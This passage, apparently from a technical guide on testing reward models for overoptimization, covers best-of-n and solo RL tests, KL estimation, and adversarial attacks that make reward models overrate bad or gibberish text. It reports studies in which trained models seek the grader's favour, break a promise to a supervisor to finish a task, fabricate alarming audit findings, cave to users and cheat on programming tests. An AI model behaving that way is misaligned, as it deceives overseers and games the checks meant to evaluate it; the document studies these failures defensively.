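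Kwa and colleagues give an example of how dependence can matter. Let quality be normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The reward model scores very good and very bad responses perfectly, but adds noise with a standard deviation of 2 to responses within one point of average. Suppose we keep only responses that score above some threshold. At a threshold of 1, their average quality is about 0.74, because many really are very good. At 3.5 it is only about 0.3, because nearly all of them are mediocre responses whose scores were raised by noise. Average quality eventually rises again toward 1, the top of the noisy range, but only at thresholds so high that almost no response passes them. Kwa and colleagues incorrectly say that it goes to zero as the threshold rises.

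This seems to conflict with *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025), which finds that when neither the goal nor the error is heavy-tailed, dependence between them does not change the nature of the effect. The two may be compatible, because a result about the most extreme scores doesn't rule out a dip at less extreme scores, which is what a developer would encounter.

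None of this shows where the errors are. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) assumes only that the reward model's average squared error on the reference policy's responses is ε². Best-of-n makes each response at most n times as likely, so the average squared error on the selected responses is at most n·ε². In the worst case, all the error is on rare responses that the reward model overrates, and best-of-n selects them.

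Against this stands the benefit of a larger n, which depends on coverage, meaning how often the reference policy already writes excellent responses. If they make up 1% of its output, the coverage coefficient C is 100. Huang and colleagues prove that the shortfall compared with a policy that writes only the excellent responses is at most a constant times

R·C·log(R/ε)/n + √(n·ε²)

where R is the largest possible reward. The first term shrinks as n grows and the second term increases. The bound is smallest when n is about (R·C·log(R/ε)/ε)^(2/3). Leaving the slowly changing logarithm aside, halving the reward model's typical error multiplies this n by about 1.6, which is less than half a nat.

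This is a worst-case guarantee, so many reward models will do better. But Huang and colleagues prove that in some cases the loss grows about as fast as the second term. They also observed a rise and fall in practice when they used an open reward model to select answers to grade-school math problems.

### How far more comparisons can take a policy

Gao and colleagues found no clean law for the effect of data. Aouad and colleagues propose one. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K nats, they argue, the achievable gain grows as

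√(min(log M, K))

More optimization stops helping once K exceeds roughly log M, and more data stops helping once log M exceeds K.

Their deliberately simple model has a large stock of possible responses, each with a gold reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Each response is relevant to a given prompt with probability p. The choice of comparisons depends on neither the rewards nor the prompt. The reference policy's choice of response can depend on the prompt, but not on the rewards. The upper limit on the gain, Δ, comes from two separate arguments.

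The KL limit uses a standard inequality: for any quantity f, its average under one distribution is at most the KL divergence from a second distribution plus the log of the average of eᶠ under the second. Let f be t(R − μ), where R is now the gold reward of the chosen response and t is any positive number. Since the reference policy chooses without knowing the rewards, the inequality gives

t·Δ ≤ K + t²σ²/2

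Dividing by t and choosing t = √(2K)/σ, which makes the right-hand side smallest, gives Δ ≤ σ√(2K).

The data limit follows from the number of responses compared. M comparisons include at most 2M different responses. Choosing a response outside the data brings no gain on average, because the data contain no information about it. On average, at most 2pM of the compared responses are relevant to the prompt. The policy therefore can't do better than pick the best of about 2pM normal draws, which gives Δ ≤ σ√(2·log(1 + 2pM)). Both limits apply, so Δ can't exceed the smaller one.

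Aouad and colleagues also show that a policy can come close to this limit. Comparing every pair among √(2M) responses gives a complete ranking, which covers 774 responses when M = 300,000. The policy then draws about eᴷ of the relevant ones at random and chooses the highest-ranked. For large budgets, the gain is about σ√(2·min(K, log(p√(2M)))). The upper limit is at most about √2 times this gain, because the log of √M is half the log of M. Noisy labels change the constants but not the pattern.

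To test the law, they trained reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on labels from their 70-billion-parameter gold model. They took 1,000 prompts with 300 comparisons each and raised M from 600 to 300,000 by adding prompts. In the noisy version, 34% of the labels differed from the clean ones. For each reward model they found the highest gold reward at any n up to 8,192, or at any strength of tilting, and fitted a straight line to it against √log M and three alternatives. The table gives R², the share of the variation that each line explains, for four of their ten settings:

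| Reward model | Labels | Method | √log M | log M | √M | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | clean | best-of-n | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6B | noisy | best-of-n | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 1.7B | noisy | best-of-n | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |
| 4B | clean | tilting | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

Across all ten settings, √log M explained between 95% and 99% of the variation. This is strong evidence that returns to data diminish very quickly, but much weaker evidence for the square root. Log M fits nearly as well everywhere, and slightly better for the smallest model with noisy labels. In statistical tests, √log M did better for the two larger models with clean labels, but neither form was clearly better for the smallest model. The two are hard to distinguish because log M only doubles, from 6.4 to 12.6, between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and over that range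 √log M is almost linear in log M.

Aouad and colleagues use the law to recommend letting the KL budget grow as log(pM), so that ten times as many comparisons would justify another 2.3 nats. Their experiments don't test this recommendation, because they measured the height of the peak but not the KL distance at which it occurred, and they didn't train a policy.

The theory doesn't predict a peak in gold reward either. The reward model in the proof gives each response its expected gold reward given the comparisons, so proxy and gold gains are equal on average and extra optimization never does harm. The theory therefore explains why gold reward levels off, but not why it falls. Nobody knows p for a real dataset, and if p is ten times smaller, the recommended KL budget is 2.3 nats lower.

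Huang and colleagues' bound gives a rough cross-check. If the squared error ε² fell in proportion to 1/M, a common rate in statistics, the best n would grow as the cube root of M, and the KL distance as a third of log M. Ten times the data would then add about 0.8 nats to the KL distance instead of 2.3. The two theories start from very different assumptions and give rates that differ by a factor of three, but both suggest that the safe distance grows only with the logarithm of the amount of data.

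### Using a measured peak distance

A measured peak is safest to rely on when conditions are close to those of the test. If a developer plans to use best-of-n with the same policy, reward model and kind of prompts, the n at the peak is a sensible upper limit, and a much smaller n will usually be almost as good.

Comparing reward models on one pool of responses is also reasonable. Wang and colleagues point out that the optimization pressure at a given n is the same for every reward model, so their gold rewards can be compared directly. Peak distance alone is a poor way to rank them. A reward model with a = 1 and b = 0.25 peaks at 4 nats, as does one with a = 0.5 and b = 0.125, but the first gives twice the gain.

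A best-of-n peak at 4 nats does not mean that reinforcement learning should stop at 4 nats. The two methods follow different formulas and use KL distance at very different rates. In Monteiro Paes and colleagues' tests on summarization and safety, best-of-n came close to the largest proxy reward theoretically possible at each KL distance, while DPO and the reinforcement learning algorithms PPO and GRPO stayed well below it.

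KL distance also measures how much a policy has changed but not how. Gao and colleagues note that a policy can move far without affecting either reward, or change its behaviour substantially with a small, well-aimed step. Wahi likewise argues that distance can limit a reward model's errors but isn't their general cause, since a serious error may occur very close to the reference policy.

The KL values themselves can be unreliable when they come from training runs. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) plots gold ratings against KL distance for a 4-billion-parameter policy and reward models of five sizes. The KL values sometimes decreased from one checkpoint to the next, and the researchers couldn't fully reconstruct how earlier code had processed them. They present the plots as descriptive, not as a validated KL budget.

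A peak distance is also an average over prompts, and single prompts can behave very differently. Gao and colleagues show which answers one small reward model chose for the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" At n = 10 it picked "A sponge", which had a gold reward of 0.48. At n = 100 it picked an answer about tornadoes, which scored −0.34. At n = 30,000 it picked one about potholes, which scored 0.55, higher than the correct answer. The gold reward for this riddle falls and then recovers, and the recovery is partly an error by the gold model.

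If gold reward is still rising at the largest n, fitting a formula to the curve will still give a peak distance, but that distance depends almost entirely on b, which is hard to estimate from the rising part of the curve.

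## What does a solo reinforcement learning run add?

Best-of-n doesn't change the policy, so it can only find errors in responses that the reference policy already produces fairly often. In reinforcement learning, each step starts from the policy that the previous step produced. If one step doubles the share of responses with a habit that the reward model overrates, the next step has twice as many examples to reinforce. A solo run deliberately lets such habits spread, in a policy that nobody intends to use.

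### Running the test

1. Freeze the reward model and make a copy of the reference policy.
2. Train the copy against the proxy reward, with little or no KL penalty.
3. Save checkpoints at regular intervals.
4. Have every checkpoint answer the same held-out prompts, score the answers with the proxy and gold rewards, and estimate the KL distance.
5. Read the answers next to the reference policy's and look for new habits.

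In step 2, a penalty would discourage the policy from producing the responses that the test is meant to find. Ideal training with a penalty ends at the tilted policy described earlier, whereas without one the policy keeps moving toward whatever scores highest. In their reinforcement learning experiments, Gao and colleagues used a penalty only when studying the penalty itself. They trained with PPO, which limits how far each update can move the policy. GRPO, a common alternative, samples a group of responses to each prompt and makes those that score above the group's average more probable.

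Without a penalty, KL distance in these experiments grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. A run that has moved 4 nats after 100 steps would be at about 16 nats after 200 and 64 after 400. Checkpoints taken at equal intervals are therefore about evenly spaced on a graph of the square root of KL distance.

Step 5 matters because a falling gold reward doesn't show what went wrong. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained a language model to investigate other models for hidden misbehaviour. They first tried two rewards that scored each investigation by itself, and the auditor exploited both by manufacturing alarming findings or announcing conclusions it hadn't established. Anyone can recognize this problem by reading a few of the transcripts, but not from a list of scores.

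Reading transcripts also works on a large scale. Rosu and Wang had a small model summarize the strategy in each of 81,000 transcripts, clustered the summaries into 14 types, and tracked how common each type was during training. A tester could do the same with the checkpoints of a solo run. A type that is absent at the start and makes up a third of the answers at the end deserves attention even if gold reward hasn't fallen, since the gold reward may share the tested model's weakness.

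### Estimating KL distance from samples

The formula for best-of-n doesn't apply to a trained policy, so the tester has to estimate the distance. The checkpoint writes a response, and both the checkpoint and the reference policy assign it a log probability, which is a sum over its tokens. The difference is

L = log π(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x)

The naive estimate of the KL distance is the average of L over many responses. It is unbiased but noisy. L is negative for the many responses that are more probable under the reference policy, although the true KL distance is never negative.

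A short calculation gives the size of the noise. Over the checkpoint's own responses, e^(−L) averages exactly 1, because multiplying π by π_ref/π gives the reference policy's probabilities, which add up to 1. If L is normally distributed with mean K and variance v, which is plausible for a sum over hundreds of tokens, the same average equals e^(−K + v/2), so v must be 2K.

| True KL distance (nats) | Standard deviation of L | Share of responses with negative L | Responses needed for a 10% standard error |
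|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.45 | 41% | 2,000 |
| 1 | 1.4 | 24% | 200 |
| 10 | 4.5 | 1% | 20 |

The naive estimate is thus at its worst early in the run. A common remedy is to average L + e^(−L) − 1 instead, which has the same expected value and is never negative. At 0.1 nats, this needs about a ninth as many responses for the same precision. But under the same assumption, its variance is e^(2K) − 1 − 2K, which exceeds that of the naive estimate above about 0.6 nats and is far too large to be useful by 10 nats.

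A better method for long runs compares the probabilities both models give to every possible next token. At each position in a sampled response, the tester computes the exact KL divergence between the two sets of probabilities, then adds up the results. This removes the noise from which token the checkpoint happened to draw.

The log probabilities have to reflect the sampling settings that produced the responses. If the checkpoint samples with top-p but the tester uses its full probabilities, the result is not the KL distance of the policy that wrote the text. The KL also has to be summed over the whole response, because the per-token average can stay level while the policy moves far from its starting point. An average of 0.02 nats per token adds up to about 4 nats over 218 tokens and 17 nats over 847 tokens, the response lengths at the beginning and end of one of Wang and colleagues' runs.

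### Comparing the two methods

Reinforcement learning uses KL distance much faster than best-of-n, so the distance at which gold reward peaks under one method can't serve as a limit for the other. Gao and colleagues found that the two methods' curves look much more alike when gold reward is plotted against proxy reward instead. If gold reward peaks in a best-of-n test when proxy reward has risen by 1.2 points, a rise of 1.2 points during reinforcement learning is a reasonable time to start checking quality closely. The match isn't exact. Reinforcement learning at first needed a larger rise in proxy reward to get the same rise in gold reward, but it later reached a higher peak in gold reward than best-of-n did. A best-of-n test may therefore make a reward model look worse than it would be in training.

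The KL penalty complicates this conversion. Gao and colleagues varied the penalty using a policy and a reward model with 1.2 billion parameters each, and found that gold reward depended only on the KL distance the policy had reached. A stronger penalty made gold reward level off sooner, much like stopping the run early. But at any given distance, runs with a penalty had a higher proxy reward and no measurable gain in gold reward, so the same rise in proxy reward corresponded to a smaller rise in gold reward than it did without a penalty.

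If gold reward depends only on distance, one run without a penalty is enough to choose a penalty for the real training. The tester finds the distance at which gold reward peaks and picks a penalty that makes the policy settle before that point. But Gao and colleagues warn that this result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, the settings of the training algorithm, and they mostly used the defaults. PPO also implicitly penalizes distance from a recent version of the policy. This implicit penalty seemed to cause less overoptimization than the explicit one, and they didn't know why. A second run with the planned penalty is therefore a sensible check.

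### Does the policy's strength matter?

A small throwaway policy takes less compute to train than a large one, and evidence from 2022 suggests that a small one is enough. Gao and colleagues optimized policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters against a reward model of 12 million parameters, and later against one of 3 billion. The larger policy wrote better responses to begin with and gained less from optimization, but gold reward peaked at almost the same KL distance for both, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was nearly the same. Gao and colleagues had expected the larger policy to overoptimize sooner. One explanation they offer is that a larger policy is a better model of the human demonstrations it learned from, and that reinforcement learning then reweights both policies in the same way.

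Two sizes are limited evidence, and Gao and colleagues' warning about stronger policies also applies here. A policy that can deliberately manipulate the reward model could work out which outputs score highly and produce them without first finding them by chance.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason to think that reinforcement learning pushes strong models in this direction. The researchers studied checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that was aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. They call a model reward-seeking if its behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. A reward-seeking model and a well-intentioned one behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers want, so the researchers changed the models' beliefs about what the grader rewards.

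They made two copies of each checkpoint and trained both on invented articles, papers and textbooks. For one copy, the documents described graders that reward list comprehensions (a compact way to write a loop in the programming language Python) and users who prefer ordinary for-loops. For the other copy, the preferences were the other way round. The measure is

grader gap = (rate of comprehensions when the grader likes them) − (rate when the grader dislikes them)

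If the documents merely made comprehensions more salient, both copies would use them more often and the gap would stay near zero. A positive gap means that the model follows the grader's preference over the user's. The researchers repeated the test with the developer and a fictional EU regulation in place of the user, and with two other features of coding style.

Over 14 coding evaluations, the average gap in the grader's favour trended upward from early to late checkpoints, though the strength of the trend varied between evaluations. When the documents set two other authorities against each other, the gap stayed comparatively flat. The accompanying paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), also describes a test of honesty. The model promises a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then finds that it can't finish the task without it. The table shows how often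 the model broke the promise, with about 300 samples for each figure:

| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

For the early checkpoint, both figures were well below the rate before the documents, probably because the documents drew attention to honesty in general. The difference between the figures for the two beliefs is therefore more informative than either figure alone.

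The measure also reflected a known difference between models. On comprehensions, the average gap was 33 points for the open model gpt-oss-120b and 86 points for a version that Redwood Research, a safety organization, had trained to cheat on tests. The gap changed far less for a version of another model, Kimi K2.5, that had a weaker tendency to cheat.

The effect may not be general. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to replicate it on published Olmo 3 checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning with automatic checkers, and did not find it. That was a course project on a single model, but it suggests that reward-seeking depends on the model or how it was trained.

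This work weakens the case for using a small policy as a stand-in for the real one. If only the real policy can reason about what the reward model favours, the solo run will miss whatever that policy finds by reasoning. Reading the policy's reasoning is only a partial safeguard, because in evaluations of reward-seeking, two o3 checkpoints took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42% of transcripts but mentioned it in only 30–32%. None of this work shows that the curves from 2022 are wrong for strong policies, since it didn't measure gold reward against KL distance, and o3's training relied on automatic checkers rather than a learned reward model.

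### What a small run can miss

A habit can only spread if the policy writes it at least occasionally. The covariance formula from the previous section holds for any trait of a response, not just gold reward. For a habit that a response either has or lacks, it becomes

rate of change of p = p(1 − p) · Δ, as 1/β increases

where p is the share of responses with the habit and Δ is how much more proxy reward they earn on average than the others. If p is zero, nothing happens. If Δ stays at 3 points, a habit that starts in one response in 10,000 reaches half of all responses when 1/β is about 3.1. A habit that starts in one in a million needs 4.6, so half as much optimization again.

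*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tested a rule of this kind, the Price equation from evolutionary biology, on small language models. The researchers built a trait that tended to appear in good answers but didn't count toward the reward, then varied how common it was and how strongly it correlated with quality. During GRPO training, the equation tracked the trait's growth very well, and a trait that appeared in no response could neither grow nor shrink. A weaker stand-in policy might never produce a subtle fabrication or a clever appeal to the reward model, in which case the solo run can't amplify it.

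The size of the run matters for the same reason. A run of 600 steps that draws 16 responses to each of four prompts per step produces 38,400 responses. A habit that starts at a rate of one in 10,000 will turn up about four times if its rate doesn't change, and a one-in-a-million habit probably won't turn up at all. Lambert (2026) reports in *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs* that the developers of a model called Beam ran reinforcement learning on 10,500 processors for four weeks and drew more than 100 million responses. The one-in-a-million habit would turn up about a hundred times in a run of that size.

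Random variation between runs can also hide a problem. Zhong (2026), in *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, repeated the 38,400-response run 60 times with different random seeds. Every run started from the same 2-billion-parameter model and used the same prompts in the same order, but 30 used one wording of the request for a rating and 30 used another. The resulting models behaved very differently. Some claimed to have feelings, one wrote strings of hyphenated words, and one learned to declare that its own answer deserved full marks. Solo runs probably vary less than this, because in Zhong's runs each model set its own reward, which could drift along with the model. A frozen reward model pulls every run toward the same high-scoring responses, but a run may still settle on one error before it finds another. If a habit emerges in one run out of five, a single run misses it 80%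 of the time, three runs miss it about half the time, and ten runs miss it 11% of the time.

Narrow prompts limit what the search can find. For example, a run on summarization can't reveal that the reward model overrates broken code. Narrow prompts may also affect which strategies the policy learns. In *Physics of RL*, a mathematical toy model, more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely, because working out what the grader rewards helps on every task, while a trick for one kind of task helps only there. With enough variety, reward-seeking becomes the dominant strategy in the model even if it is very rare at the start. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, develops a more general framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. Researchers could use such measurements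 to test the toy model's prediction. If the prediction is right, a solo run on a few thousand similar prompts is less likely to produce a reward-seeking policy than the real training is.

A short run can stop before gold reward peaks. In one of Wang and colleagues' runs, gold reward rose until step 370, so a 300-step test would have shown steady improvement. It may be possible to extrapolate from a short run. Yuchen et al. found in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* that the main direction of change in a model's parameters evolves linearly during training. Their method predicts the final update from the early part of a run, which made training up to 2.5 times faster and kept more than 96% of the reasoning performance. But predictable parameters don't guarantee a predictable gold reward, because a policy can move steadily in one direction while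 its answers grow from too short to about right to too long.

A solo run can also give too pessimistic a result, because it freezes the reward model, whereas many developers collect fresh feedback during training and retrain it. Gao and colleagues estimate the benefit of retraining from their reinforcement learning formula. If training covers a total distance d (the square root of KL distance) in k equal stages, with a new reward model for each, gold reward is higher by b·d·log k than with a single stage. With a = 1, b = 0.25 and d = 10, a single stage gives a gain of 4.2, and four stages give 7.7. This assumes that each new reward model is as robust as the last and that the distances simply add up. They tested neither assumption. The estimate does suggest that a developer who plans four stages should look most closely at the test results within the first quarter of the total d.

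### When the run is worth its cost

A solo run can require less text than a best-of-n test. A run like Zhong's generates 38,400 responses, a small fraction of the 12.6 million in Coste and colleagues' pool. At the speed Coste and colleagues reported, generating those responses would take about two processor-hours, although the training updates and a larger policy would add to that.

Reinforcement learning takes more work than best-of-n mainly because each reward model needs its own runs, whereas all of them can share one best-of-n pool. Suppose the tester uses three seeds, saves 12 checkpoints from each and scores 500 answers per checkpoint. That takes 18,000 gold scores for one reward model and 180,000 for ten. Scoring on this scale is affordable with a judge model but usually not with human raters.

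It therefore makes sense to compare all the candidates with best-of-n and use reinforcement learning only on the one or two that do best. The developer can reject a reward model without a training run if its gold curve already falls at n = 16. If the developer plans to use only best-of-n, a solo run tests the reward model with an optimization method that won't be used.

A solo reinforcement learning run is worth doing when real training will go well beyond the 8 to 10 nats that best-of-n can reach, especially if gold reward is still rising at the end of the best-of-n curve. It is also the better choice when the developer is worried about habits that the reference policy rarely shows. If the policy to be trained is a strong reasoning model, the tester should use that model in the solo run, even if this means fewer steps. A longer run with a small model would show more of the curve, but the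 small model might make different mistakes from the policy to be trained.

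## What does adversarial search find that sampling misses?

Best-of-n tests and solo runs measure the average effect of optimization. The tester averages gold reward over the responses that a policy writes, so an error counts only as often as the policy makes it. Adversarial search looks for the worst case, a bad response that the reward model scores highly, however rarely the reference policy would write it.

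Best-of-n tests and solo runs also depend on the policy writing a bad response by chance at least once. An adversarial search uses the reward model's scores to guide its next step, so it can find responses that would almost never turn up in a sample.

The usual result is an attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce a response the reward model ranks above a better one. A less constrained search finds more errors, but the responses that expose them look less like what a language model would write during training.

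### Edits that shouldn't raise the score

The most restricted searches change only the surface of an existing response, such as its spelling, layout or choice of synonyms. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (Akter et al., 2026) uses controlled edits of this kind. If the meaning stays the same and the score goes up, the increase can't reflect better content. The tester therefore needs good evidence that the edits preserved the meaning, but doesn't need a gold score for every variant.

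Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, show that a long search can find small edits that make a reward model score a worse response above a good one. They took 100 prompts, each with one good response and three worse ones that their 3-billion-parameter reward model ranked correctly. They then edited the worse responses for up to 512 steps, stopping when one outscored the good one. At each step, the search tried 256 edited versions and kept the 16 best.

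Simple typing errors and repeated, deleted or swapped words succeeded for 93% of the responses. Replacing words with a language model's suggestions succeeded for 99%, after an average of 49 steps. Inserting an unrelated sentence into a good response raised its score only 2% of the time.

A hundred typing errors won't turn a bad answer into a good one, so attacks that succeed by adding them are clear failures of the reward model. Successful word replacements are harder to interpret because a new word can change the answer's meaning and might even correct a mistake.

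The search budget, or how many attempts an attack gets, also matters a great deal. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) tried two older attacks designed for text classifiers. TextFooler replaces words with synonyms, and StyleAdv rewrites the text in another style, such as Shakespearean English. With 50 attempts per prompt, TextFooler made the reward model disagree with the gold reward on 19% of test prompts and StyleAdv on none. Neither attack produced a terrible response that scored above average. Tamber and colleagues' search could score up to 131,000 versions of a response, and they warn that a smaller budget can make a reward model look more robust than it is.

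### Steering a response as it is written

A search can also write new responses instead of editing old ones. Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, let a language model propose the five most likely next tokens and use the reward model to choose among them. To find bad responses with high scores, they start from a policy trained on reversed preferences, which tends to write bad responses, and at each position pick the token that maximizes

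r(x, text so far plus the token) + α · log(probability of the token)

The second term keeps the text readable, and α sets its weight. The search for good responses with low scores starts from a normally trained policy and steers it toward low reward. The reward model was trained to score complete responses, so its score for an unfinished one is only a rough guide, but using that score avoids having to complete the response for every candidate token.

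The guided search was tested on two safety datasets, using reward models based on Mistral 7B. Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4 checked whether the new responses were still as harmful or harmless as the originals. Two simpler methods, random edits and asking a language model to vary particular attributes, found bad responses that the reward models overrated but largely failed to find good responses that they underrated. The guided search was much better at finding these underrated responses.

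In one example, a refusal to help with a cyberattack, written with erratic capital letters, scored −1.2, while an answer that cooperated scored 2.1. The capitals may not fully explain the gap. The response marked as preferred in the dataset also cooperated and scored 3.3, so the reward model may have learned from its labels to favor cooperating with harmful requests.

With ten or more candidate tokens instead of five, the search found more bad responses that the reward model overrated, but the text was less readable. Pathmanathan and Huang stayed with five to keep meaningless text out of the data they later used for retraining.

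### Training a policy to attack

Bukharin and colleagues' own method, Adv-RM, trains a language model to write responses that fool the reward model. The attacker needs some way to tell that a response is bad, and a second reward model supplies it. Let R₁ be the score from the reward model under attack and R₂ the score from the second model, both rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The attacker's reward is

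R₁(x, y) − λ·R₂(x, y) if R₁(x, y) > T(x), and R₁(x, y) − C otherwise

T(x) is the average R₁ of the reference policy's responses to the prompt. The weight λ was 8, 10 or 12. C is a large constant, of size 25, that makes missing the threshold worse than any other outcome. The paper's appendix gives C the wrong sign.

Here are some made-up scores with T = 0, λ = 10 and C = 25:

| Response | R₁ | R₂ | Attacker's reward |
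|---|---|---|---|
| Good answer | 0.5 | 0.5 | −4.5 |
| Padded answer that both models overrate | 2 | 2 | −18 |
| Odd text that the first model strongly overrates | 3 | −1 | 13 |
| Terrible text that the first model finds slightly above average | 0.5 | −3 | 30.5 |
| Terrible text that neither model likes | −0.5 | −3 | −25.5 |

The attacker gets the most reward for text that the first model scores as acceptable and the second scores as terrible. A policy in ordinary training, by contrast, gets more reward for the text in the third row than for the text in the fourth. The formula also steers the attacker away from the padded answer, because both models overrate it. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that their search can miss responses that every reward model overrates.

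The attack needed a large λ because an attacker that maximized plain disagreement might find good responses to which both models give high but different scores. In an experiment with a known gold reward, the success rate on the training prompts fell from 93% to 16% when the two models had equal weight, and to zero without the threshold.

That experiment used two 8-billion-parameter reward models that differed only in the order of their training data, and a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard. An attack succeeded if its R₁ reward was above the reference policy's average and its gold reward was more than 1.96 standard deviations below average. On 128 test prompts, with four attempts at each, Adv-RM succeeded every time, while TextFooler and StyleAdv never succeeded.

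Bukharin and colleagues then attacked three large reward models that had done very well on RewardBench, a standard accuracy test. The attacker was always an 8-billion-parameter model. Four people judged 50 pairs per method without knowing which attack had produced them, and two language models judged 128 prompts each. The table shows how often the judge preferred the response that the reward model had ranked lower:

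| Reward model | Adv-RM, human judges | Adv-RM, DeepSeek-R1 | Adv-RM, Llama 405B | TextFooler, human judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 100% | 99% | 99% | 20% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 83% | 71% | 24% | 13% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 79% | 76% | 82% | 18% |

The attack succeeded about as often against the 340-billion-parameter model as against the 70-billion one, so size gave little protection. It found different weaknesses in each model. The 27-billion-parameter model gave high scores to responses that repeated the prompt, the 70-billion one to long answers with nonsense in the middle, and the 340-billion one to text without punctuation. Attacks that worked on one reward model had little or no effect on the others.

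The 24% in the table is probably due more to the judge than to the attack, since people confirmed 83% of the attacks on the same reward model. Bukharin and colleagues warn that these attacks may fool language-model judges too.

Adv-RM takes a lot of compute. Training the attacker took 192 processor-hours, as much as training an ordinary policy of the same size. The full method, with two rounds of attack and retraining, took 672 hours, three times the 224 hours of standard RLHF. When the policy is the same size as the attacker, a tester who only wants to know how training will turn out could run the training instead. The attack saves compute when the policy is much larger than the attacker.

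Another approach trains the attacker against a detector instead of a second reward model. In Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, the attacker is called the Hacker and the detector the Auditor. The Auditor is a small network that reads the reward model's internal activations and estimates A, the probability that a high-scoring response is genuinely good. The Hacker maximizes

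r(x, y) + λ_A · log A − β · KL(Hacker ‖ π_ref)

Log A is −0.1 when the Auditor gives a response a 90% probability of being genuine, and −4.6 when it gives 1%. The Hacker therefore has to find responses that score highly and also look genuine inside the reward model. The Auditor keeps training on the Hacker's latest responses, while the KL penalty keeps those responses close to normal language.

The table shows how often three known faults occurred before training, in a Hacker trained on all three, and in a policy trained with ordinary PPO. PPO's length result was an average number of tokens, so it has no comparable percentage.

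| Fault | Before training | Hacker | Ordinary PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving in when a user disputes a correct answer | 36% | 69% | 72% |
| Excessive length | 8% | 78% | not comparable |
| Cheating on programming tests | 4% | 60% | 61% |

Faults also spread from one task to another. A Hacker trained only on programming gave in to users 59% of the time, up from 36%, even though it was not rewarded for doing so.

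Ordinary training thus produced two of the faults at least as often as the Hacker did. By these figures, the adversarial search didn't uncover a kind of fault that a solo run would miss. It mainly produced many exploits that were hard to tell from good responses. The researchers used these exploits to train the Auditor and repair the reward model.

### Gibberish with top scores

The least constrained search does not require the text to be readable. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (Zhang, Huo et al., 2026) uses a fixed table to replace each token the attacker writes with a different one before the reward model scores the text. At first, the attacker writes ordinary sentences, which the reward model receives as nonsense. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the attacker until the nonsense scores well. This method needs only the scores, not the reward model's parameters or a second reward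 model.

They made two versions of the table. One randomly shuffles the vocabulary, and the other interprets one model's token numbers using another model's vocabulary. The tests used eight responses to each of 100 prompts, and an attack succeeded if it outscored GPT-5's answer to the same prompt. These are the results for two 8-billion-parameter reward models, of which the Llama-based one ranked first on RewardBench 2:

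| Text | Llama-based model, average score | Success | Qwen-based model, average score | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5's answers | 17.5 | – | 8.1 | – |
| Random tokens | −3.4 | 0% | −7.9 | 1% |
| Attack, other model's vocabulary | 33.6 | 97.6% | 16.9 | 97.9% |
| Attack, shuffled vocabulary | 43.8 | 100% | 14.8 | 92.9% |

The attack used optimization to find high-scoring patterns, which were repeated fragments of code and of several languages. Random nonsense scored badly, so the reward models weren't rewarding strangeness in general. The shuffled text also scored badly before optimization, averaging −18.2 on the Llama-based model, with only 1.1% of responses beating GPT-5's answers.

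Kwa and colleagues' test on random tokens, described earlier, found roughly normal scores for most of the models and inputs it covered. Zhang and colleagues tested different reward models, but showed that random sequences can all score poorly while a search finds others with extremely high scores. This limits what one can conclude from the random-token test.

The scores were also very sensitive to length. When Zhang and colleagues cut off one set of attacks at 1,792 tokens, the average score was about 7, less than half the average for GPT-5's answers. At the full 2,048 tokens, it was above 30. A tester who checked only the first part of these responses would have missed the high scores.

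### Could training reach these errors?

A serious objection is that an exploit does no harm in training if no policy would ever write it there. Pathmanathan and Huang argue similarly that a reward model won't guide a policy toward odd text that the policy doesn't already write. This is true of best-of-n, but reinforcement learning can make a very rare behavior common.

One way to judge whether training could reach an exploit is to estimate how likely the reference policy is to write it. According to the previous section's formula for the spread of habits, a fault that starts with a small probability p and scores Δ higher in proxy reward than other responses reaches half of all responses when Δ/β is about log(1/p). The gibberish that scored 26 points above GPT-5's answers was 2,048 tokens long. If the reference policy gave each token a probability of 1%, log(1/p) would be about 9,400 nats,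 and β would have to be below 0.003 for the gibberish to reach half of all responses. Even with β that low, the policy would in practice never sample such a response, so training could not reinforce it.

This example probably overstates the distance, because many different strings may score highly, and language models readily continue a repetition once it has started. But a policy that starts from good answers would have to become much less coherent before it reached high-scoring nonsense, and the initial scores of the shuffled text suggest that the reward model would give it low scores along the way.

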